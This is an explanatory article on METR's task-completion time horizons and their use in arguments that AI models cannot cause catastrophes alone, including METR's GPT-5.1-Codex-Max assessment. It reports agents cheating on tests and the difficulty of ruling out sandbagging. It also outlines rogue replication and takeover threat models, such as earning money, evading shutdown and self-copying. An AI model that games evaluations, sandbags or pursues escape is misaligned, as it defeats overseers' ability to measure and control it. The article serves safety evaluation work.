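# Task-completion time horizons as a proposed limit on autonomous AI hazards

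## What is a time horizon, and how is it measured?

A task-completion time horizon measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing, without help, a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do autonomously and whether those abilities could become dangerous.

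Safety evaluators have also used time horizons to judge whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself. Any such catastrophe would presumably require a long stretch of connected work, which a system with a short horizon seems unable to finish. Whether this inference holds depends first on what a time horizon measures.

Time horizons are measured on AI agents. A language model only produces text, but an agent runs one in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and selects the input the model receives at each step. A time horizon measures the model and scaffold together. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its testing software in January 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes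 to 78, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are well within the error bars, though o3 scored significantly better on the old system when METR compared the results task by task.

### Tasks and human baselines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 varied software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at a fixed eight hours. The remaining 66 were "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. The team wrote these so that the scale could also measure models from before 2023.

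At the bottom of the range, a three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. A program scores every task, so each task must have a clear criterion of success and contain everything needed to meet it.

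METR then pays people to do the same tasks and times them. These "baseliners" are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 HCAST tasks without a human baseline, the researchers estimated the length.

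That procedure relies on several conventions. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, published by METR, one of the paper's lead authors explains that the team left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would have increased the estimated task times. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have raised them by about 25%.

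A larger issue is that the baseliners start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so they take longer than someone who knows it. Kwa and colleagues checked this effect on a small set of real issues from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an outsider eight hours but might take an insider about an hour.

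### From test runs to a horizon

In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses six attempts per task. Before the test runs, METR tries the agent on a separate small set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures. This process of getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. After the runs, software and human reviewers look for cheating, meaning runs in which the agent raised its score by exploiting the test.

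Every run then counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task yields a continuous score, the pass mark stands for human performance; on RE-Bench, for instance, it is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 H − log2 t)))

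Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimates H and b separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks from one family resemble each other, so each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms. The base-2 version differs only in the scale of b and has the convenience that one unit is one doubling of task length.)

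When t equals H the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, which is why H is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate p, solving the equation for t gives

t = H × 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/b)

and for p = 0.8 this becomes H × 2^(−1.386/b). Take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, a gap of some 3.4 doublings, so b is about 0.41. On that curve the model's predicted success rate is about 60% at six hours, 50% at twelve and 40% at twenty-four. The decline is gentle, and a 50% horizon is plainly no wall. Among the models in the 2025 study the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a somewhat steeper curve.

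The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and results at one end move the other. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment that counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

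This method can't measure time horizons at reliability levels much above 80%. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabeled. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### What counts as one task

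Any long piece of work contains shorter ones, so the measure needs a rule about where one task ends and the next begins. METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for a few particular items also counts as a short task repeated, because many people could each search a share. METR's typical example of a task that really lasts many hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

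Task length therefore measures work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. It has no fixed relation to a project's total labor or calendar time. An operation that takes ten thousand hours of labor could have a short task length if most of that work can be split into independent tasks. So comparing a horizon with a catastrophe "that would take a team a year" requires stating how much of that year is work whose steps depend on each other.

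The rule also becomes harder to apply as tasks get longer. All the tasks in METR's collection are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. The January note asks whether an AI with a hypothetical three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job unaided. Its author says there is "no right answer", since no task in the collection involves going back and forth with a person.

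### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, but it is most often confused with how long the agent runs. Leaving an agent running for a week does not give it a one-week horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs only a fraction of that time to complete tasks that take people two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up.

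An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having a 50% chance of completing each one. The result can depend more on how well the task suits the agent than on luck in a particular run. METR examined how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. Horizons can also be very different outside software.

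A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues gave o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, for example, but it succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Looser descriptions get this wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, although it later explains the method correctly.

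### The values so far

The original study found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (about seven months) between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

In January 2026 METR replaced the task collection with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the other lengths are estimates. On the new collection, the doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days, though METR did not retest three early models and used their old values instead. The doubling time was 130.8 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 88.6 days since 2024. On the older collection, the figures for those two later periods were 165.3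 and 108.9 days.

Part of that apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the change an improvement that justifies the break in continuity.

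On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had penalized steep slopes (a standard statistical technique called regularization), which made every curve a little too flat. Most tasks in the collection are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flattened curve crosses 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, a secondary source. After the correction, METR gives 11 hours 59 minutes. The table lists results from the two fits separately.

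| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | before correction |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | before correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | before correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | before correction |
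| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 14.5 h | 6–98 h | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | – | after correction |

All the doubling times above also predate the correction. The correction lowered recent values most, so the corrected trend should be slightly slower. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest of those rates.

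METR computes a confidence interval for each model's horizon by resampling its data 10,000 times, drawing first task families, then tasks, then runs, and repeating the fit on each sample. The interval shows how much the horizon could change with a different draw of tasks of the same kind. It has normally extended a factor of two in each direction, and its upper end moves further out as models approach the longest tasks available. These errors affect all models alike, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. A claim about what a particular model cannot do depends on that model's horizon, which is less certain than the slope.

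Values after Claude Opus 4.6 are in dispute. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) also reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues revised the measurement again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

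## How is a short horizon used to argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe on its own?

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power justify a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI developers and evaluators have adopted the practice. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: it is incapable of causing one, outside controls will prevent it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

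An inability argument is the argument that a model is too weak to cause the harm, whatever it tries. It tends to come first because it requires no knowledge of the model's goals, which are hard to establish by testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, says the case that AI systems will not commit disastrous sabotage "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about a model's inclinations once the risk becomes harder to rule out.

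Most inability arguments deal with one threat at a time. Showing that a model can't help to make a pathogen reveals little about whether it can break into a power company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an earlier version of the company's framework, required it to map the most likely threat models before declaring a model safely below its danger thresholds. These threat models were combinations of actors, routes of attack, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. Anthropic also had to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. Testing for more threats can't fully make that case, because it concerns the threats that the tests leave out.

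The horizon argument rests on the assumption that any catastrophe an AI system could cause alone requires a long operation, in which the system has to gather resources, avoid detection and recover from setbacks. If so, a model that cannot complete long tasks could not carry out any of these operations, including those that nobody has thought of. The task length of such an operation is its required length. Under the horizon argument, a model whose measured time horizon is well below the required length cannot carry out the operation.

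### Early versions of the idea

The idea of using task duration to separate weaker AI systems from stronger ones predates METR's measurements. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed it to make the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) more precise. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup.

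Ngo expected length to be an obstacle because staying coherent over time is difficult, even for humans. Longer tasks also take a language model further from the material it was trained on. Training on longer tasks takes more computing power and time, which limits how much data developers can gather. In 2023 he judged existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. He also predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days.

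Ngo's definition is broader than METR's measure. A t-AGI has to win on most cognitive tasks, while METR's horizon comes from software tasks, so anyone who uses it to rule out other kinds of operation has to assume that it carries over to them. Ngo also said that projects that take humans much longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can "almost always" be broken into subtasks that don't require the full context. He meant this as a reason to think that a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything. But shorter and more harmful projects might be divisible in the same way. If so, a model with a much shorter horizon could contribute to them piece by piece, which counts against any limit based on length.

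Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 used task length as a test. A model would cross the policy's threshold for autonomous AI research and development (R&D) if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or dramatically accelerate AI progress, achieving two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate in one year. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to perform autonomously "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". In an appendix, Anthropic specifies that the hours are those a human expert in the domain would need, and describes the tasks as possible precursors to automated AI R&D or to full autonomous replication, in which a system earns its own revenue and uses it to run copies of itself that are hard to shut down.

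This is a small-scale version of the horizon argument, in which a model that can't do an afternoon's programming presumably can't replace a researcher. A model that passed the checkpoint might still have been far from the threshold, so Anthropic would then have tested for the full threshold. The company aimed to have stronger protections against theft of the model in place, or nearly so, by that time.

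The checkpoint replaced a stricter rule. The first version of the policy, from 2023, already referred to tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours, but it automatically required the company's next level of safeguards, ASL-3, once a model showed early abilities for autonomous replication. Anthropic wrote in its list of changes that it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, would require such safeguards. A critic in the online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had "downgraded" the trigger without explaining its reasoning. The complaint seems largely fair, because the list of changes gives Anthropic's new conclusion but little of the argument for it.

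In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the research threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic kept the 2–8 hour checkpoint and used it to rule out that a model had reached either threshold. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the new table of thresholds has no such checkpoint. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, doesn't have one either, although Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. By then the checkpoint could hardly have ruled anything out, because the leading models' 50% horizons had entered the 2–8 hour range during 2025 on METR's measure, though the checkpoint never specified a success rate.

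### The six premises

Written out in full, the horizon argument rests on six premises:

1. The operation has a required length. It involves at least that much connected work, which METR would count as one task.
2. The model's measured horizon is well below the required length.
3. The horizon carries over to the domains of the operation. METR tests mostly software, whereas a catastrophe might call for laboratory work, fraud or persuasion.
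4. Success far beyond the horizon is too rare to matter, even though success rates decline only gradually with task length.
5. Nobody can split the work into tasks short enough for the model. This has to hold for scaffolds that divide up a job, for groups of agents working together, and for people who take on some of the parts.
6. The measurement does not understate the model's ability, and it stays valid for the period that the argument covers. Weak elicitation could make a horizon too short, as could deliberate underperformance by the model, known as sandbagging. New models or better scaffolds could also make it out of date.

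The argument works only if all six premises hold. For example, a hundredfold gap between the model's horizon and the length of the operation offers little protection if the operation divides neatly into a few hundred short tasks. Confidence in the premises must also be high enough for the stakes. A one-in-twenty chance of success would count as failure for an agent used to write software, but the same chance of causing a catastrophe would be alarming, especially if the agent could try again.

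The premises about length and domain are much harder to establish when the argument is used as a general limit. For a single named threat, an evaluator only has to know how long one operation would be and what kinds of work it would involve. To cover catastrophes that nobody has listed, the evaluator needs a minimum length for any route to catastrophe, and a horizon that holds in every domain the shortest route might involve. The argument fails if the evaluator overlooks a shorter route, just as a list of tests fails if it omits a threat. The general version therefore improves on a list only if people can bound the length of unknown operations more confidently than they can list the operations themselves.

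### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The fullest use of this reasoning is in METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR's ultimate concern was AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and possibly kill large numbers of people. The abilities needed for that seemed far off, so METR focused on two precursors. One was AI R&D automation, which METR defined as AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown. If AI systems lacked the abilities for either, METR considered the overall risk of takeover likely to be low.

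Both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases a model. METR therefore assessed OpenAI's current model and also tried to set an upper bound on what the company might develop over the following six months. Its earlier report on GPT-5 had covered "incremental development", defined as improvement no greater than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR later saw that this definition was circular, because the assurance of safety applied only if the improvements turned out to be small. Using a fixed period avoids this problem but requires a forecast of how much models will improve in that time.

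The measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the same older task collection. The 80% horizon was about half an hour. METR gave the agent its largest budget to date, 32 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The result fell between the horizons expected from doubling times of seven months and four months, so METR treated the model as consistent with the existing trend.

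To extend the trend, METR used a bootstrap, the resampling procedure behind its confidence intervals. Each resample of the data produced a growth rate for the horizons of OpenAI's models over the past years and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR projected that horizon forward at that rate, starting the clock 60 days early in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. For every future date it then took the 97.5th percentile, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded. The outcome was a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly that level in February, though the projection covered only OpenAI's models.)

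This was a cautious way to read the trend. The 60-day shift alone raises a projected horizon by about 22% if horizons double every seven months, and by about 41% if they double every four. Over seven months (five until April, plus the shift), a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5 hours 24 minutes at the slower rate and 9 hours at the faster. METR's worst case is higher because it also allows that the true horizon may already have been well above the measured one.

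METR thought most reasonable extrapolations from the same data would stay below 20 hours, so it rounded its bound up to that figure for the rest of the argument. These estimates assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. METR said it could not rule out either, and noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

### Was the measured horizon too low?

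A projection that starts too low will also end too low, so METR looked for reasons why it might have underestimated the model. It reviewed failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. It also used GPT-5 to screen 385 runs for cheating. The screening flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating, which METR scored as failures. Different choices on these two matters give noticeably different horizons:

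| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min–5 h 50 min) |
| Without the seven problematic tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes together | about 5 h 15 min (2 h–17 h 24 min) |

METR wrote that even the last figure "still seems far from concerning", but its upper end is more concerning than that suggests. The projection grew by a factor of about 2.3 between the top of the main interval and the worst case for April. The same growth from 17 hours 24 minutes would give 40 hours, twice the bound that METR relied on. METR had good reasons to reject this reading, since cheating isn't the ability it wanted to measure, and removing faulty tasks only where the agent failed biases the result upward. Still, the 20-hour bound depends on how METR handled cheating and faulty tasks as well as on the forecast.

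It also lay beyond what the tests could measure well. To estimate the longest horizon they could measure, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that most tasks used to calculate the original horizons take people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them.

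Changing the scaffold didn't raise the horizon. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which produced an estimated horizon of less than an hour. It also tried a simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which condenses an agent's accumulated history as it works. Both seemed to do worse than METR's standard scaffold, though the comparison used a somewhat different set of tasks. These trials bear only slightly on whether someone could split up a long operation, because METR described no test in which several agents shared one job or people did part of it.

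Sandbagging was harder to exclude. METR thought the model could probably recognize when it was being tested. It examined 81 transcripts in which the model's written reasoning was visible and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning in an earlier dataset, so it could have missed some. METR called its own evidence weak and relied partly on the fact that the results matched other benchmarks and the developer's expectations. It also argued that a model whose 80% horizon was probably under two hours was unlikely to sabotage the tests in a sophisticated way. METR based the two-hour figure on projections from earlier models rather than on the tests in question, which would have made the argument circular.

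### The assurances from OpenAI

Several of these points rested on information that only OpenAI had, so METR listed the assumptions and asked the company about each one. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, that it had shared any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that the results fitted the trend it expected from the growth in computing power used for training. OpenAI added that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work internally, and that some human oversight applied wherever the model could perform security-critical functions.

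The 20-hour bound was a separate item on the list. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then provided confidential information, and METR said the bound was justified. Outsiders cannot check that judgment because the information is confidential. METR did not independently verify any of the statements and assumed they were true for the assessment.

METR had first used such a checklist for GPT-5. It wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the company's answers had increased its confidence in the measurements, but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable. Including the answers is probably better than leaving the assumptions unstated, though it means that the inability argument relied on the word of the developer whose model was under review.

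OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the review concerned confidential information, and it said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It still advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### From 20 hours to low risk

A bound of 20 hours meant that OpenAI's agents would probably fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert software engineer longer than that. METR's examples of such tasks included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, writing an efficient solver for ultimate tic-tac-toe and programming a text adventure from a specification. METR had very few tasks this long, and two of its five examples were entirely hypothetical. It tested the agent on the text adventure and on a program that tells the user when and where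 to stargaze. The agent failed all five attempts at each, including those by an early version of the model, although one stargazing attempt partly succeeded.

Failing more than half the time is only a modest limit on what an agent can do. METR expected 80% horizons to remain about four times shorter than 50% horizons. At that slope, an agent with the worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would still complete around 40% of 20-hour tasks. To conclude that the risk was low, METR also had to show that the two precursors demand much more capability than this, and it drew on experience with agents outside the tests.

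In METR's experience, agents did worse in messy real settings than their scores suggested. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In METR's controlled trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI tools on short tasks, even though 50% horizons were already around an hour. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as a rough upper bound on real-world ability.

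For AI R&D automation, the argument depended on the time people spend checking an agent's work. If engineers must still spend a fraction s of their former working time on review, their speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however quickly the AI writes code. METR judged that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail likely takes more than 10% of the time writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. A tenfold acceleration would therefore require nearly full automation of engineering with minimal oversight. Agents that fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks do not seem reliable enough for that.

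METR argued that rogue replication would require an agent to acquire and defend resources while hiding from law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams. The agent would need to be significantly more robust than the projected agents and handle much more complex operations than they could. After also allowing for the gap between test scores and real-world performance, METR concluded that rogue replication looked "very unlikely".

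Neither argument states a required length in hours. METR judged that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would fall below the level it considered necessary for both dangers, based on how much reliability and complexity they involve. It used the horizon mainly as a general indicator of ability, alongside real-world observations. The conclusion therefore depends less on exactly how long an operation would take, but it is also harder to say at what horizon METR would have stopped drawing it.

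### What METR left out

METR judged both precursors unlikely and concluded that the takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low, provided the trend held. It did not assess whether the model was aligned, meaning whether its goals matched those of its developers. The report also excluded misuse, persuasion, the effects of widespread use in society, and abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because it left out misuse, the argument covered only what agents might do without human accomplices.

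METR also left out sabotage by AI models inside the companies that develop them. It had assessed this for GPT-5 but found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought it might need to work much more closely with the developer to make a convincing assessment. It did consider whether the model could have tampered with the evidence for its own evaluation.

METR also stated that "there may be other paths to risk that we have not covered". An AI system could contribute to a takeover without being capable of AI R&D automation or rogue replication, for instance by sabotaging work at AI developers or other institutions that use agents heavily. If nobody detected and corrected the damage, it could weaken later efforts to prevent a takeover. METR's low estimate of takeover risk therefore depended on the belief that most of the danger would involve one of those two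 capabilities, and the measured horizon could not provide evidence for that belief.

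## How long an operation would an autonomous catastrophe need?

Nobody has timed a skilled person on an operation that could end in an AI takeover. No human has carried out rogue replication or could do it the way an AI would, because people can't copy themselves onto rented computers. Any task length given as the requirement for these operations, or for automating AI R&D, is therefore an estimate.

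Evaluators can divide an operation into stages and judge how hard each one is, or ask what ordinary work a model would have to be able to do before it became dangerous. Either way, they have to separate difficulty from duration, because waiting and repetition make an operation last longer without adding to its task length.

### The stages of rogue replication

METR set out rogue replication as a threat model in November 2024, but its staff had already listed most of the abilities involved. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it if it can make money, buy computing power, install its own scaffold and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They did not require the system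 to steal its weights from its developer, because they wanted the threshold to cover models that had already leaked. The operation is shorter for a leaked model, because somebody else has completed the first stage.

Making money is mostly a matter of repeating short tasks, although it looks like a long one. The 2023 paper suggests freelance work or cybercrime as sources of income. A freelance programming job might take a person a few hours, and under METR's rule a hundred unrelated jobs count as a short task done a hundred times. The connected work is keeping open the accounts that hold the money, which requires an agent to pass identity checks, keep its story consistent and avoid repeating whatever led a bank to close its previous account.

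Renting computing power is similar. It is a routine purchase for anyone with money and an identity the provider accepts, and renting more means making the same purchase again.

Installing a copy can also be quick. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had an agent copy itself through a chain of three deliberately weak test machines, which took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. Keeping many copies running is harder. Setting up a language model to run reliably despite hardware failures is close to what a rogue population would need, and it is one of METR's examples of a task that would take an expert more than 20 hours. METR estimated that figure without timing anyone, but it is about the closest there is to a measure in expert hours of any stage of rogue replication.

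Evading shutdown takes a long time because it is hard, as police, cloud providers and fraud-prevention teams respond to what the agents do and each escape changes the conditions for the next one. The work has no natural end, and its difficulty depends on how hard defenders search for the agents. A few copies that nobody is looking for might need almost no evasion, but a large population would have to survive a deliberate search. The length of operation needed for rogue replication therefore depends partly on the defenders. METR judged that agents with a 20-hour horizon would fall short, largely because of this stage.

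The 2023 tests also suggest that obstacles matter more than the number of steps. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks they considered easier than replication, such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but completed only the easiest tasks because they could not overcome obstacles that arose along the way.

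Models have since become much better at the separate skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and to keep lasting access to the machines. The weakness at installing copies may have been temporary, given the later result from Air and colleagues.

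AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. A real attempt would require several actions in sequence without being detected, and AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed at this. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. The scores also don't measure the length of the whole operation. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would have about a 13% chance of completing all four, and discovery could end the attempt at any point.

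Rogue replication also creates a problem for the horizon argument as a whole. Kinniment and colleagues argued that once a system can replicate, it may become much harder to bound what it can do. The copies could spend their money on further copies, fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolds and possibly train more capable successors. If so, the agents' initial horizon would only have to cover the early phase, while the population was small and drew little attention, and that phase looks like the shortest part of the operation.

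### AI R&D automation

Automating AI R&D changes how a company works and involves many tasks, so its required length is the length of the longest tasks that AI would have to take over before research sped up more than tenfold. Much of the calendar time in AI research is spent waiting for training runs, and much of the labor is spent running similar experiments with different settings, but neither requires a long horizon. Finding out why a large training system fails every few days might require one, as might deciding over several months which line of research deserves more computing power.

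Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time-horizon study, explained in the January 2026 note for METR that a horizon is hard to convert into a research speed-up because one would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human work to fix.

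Forecasters have nevertheless estimated the required horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use METR's trend to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, which they define as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a reasonable stand-in for AI R&D automation, given METR's view that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

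METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so a year is about 2,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which fell short of the new one-year requirement by a factor of about 1,700 and of the old three-year requirement by more than 5,000. With exponential growth, cutting the requirement to a third removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo now assumes. Together with that faster doubling time and other changes, the cut moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

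After a strong model impressed him, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon needed to fully automate coding. He gave no new measurement of how long a software engineer's hardest tasks are. His inference is fair, because a model that does far more useful work than its horizon suggested is evidence that long horizons matter less. But it is a problem for the horizon-based safety argument, which compares a model with a fixed requirement. In this case a better model came closer to the requirement and also led him to lower his estimate of it.

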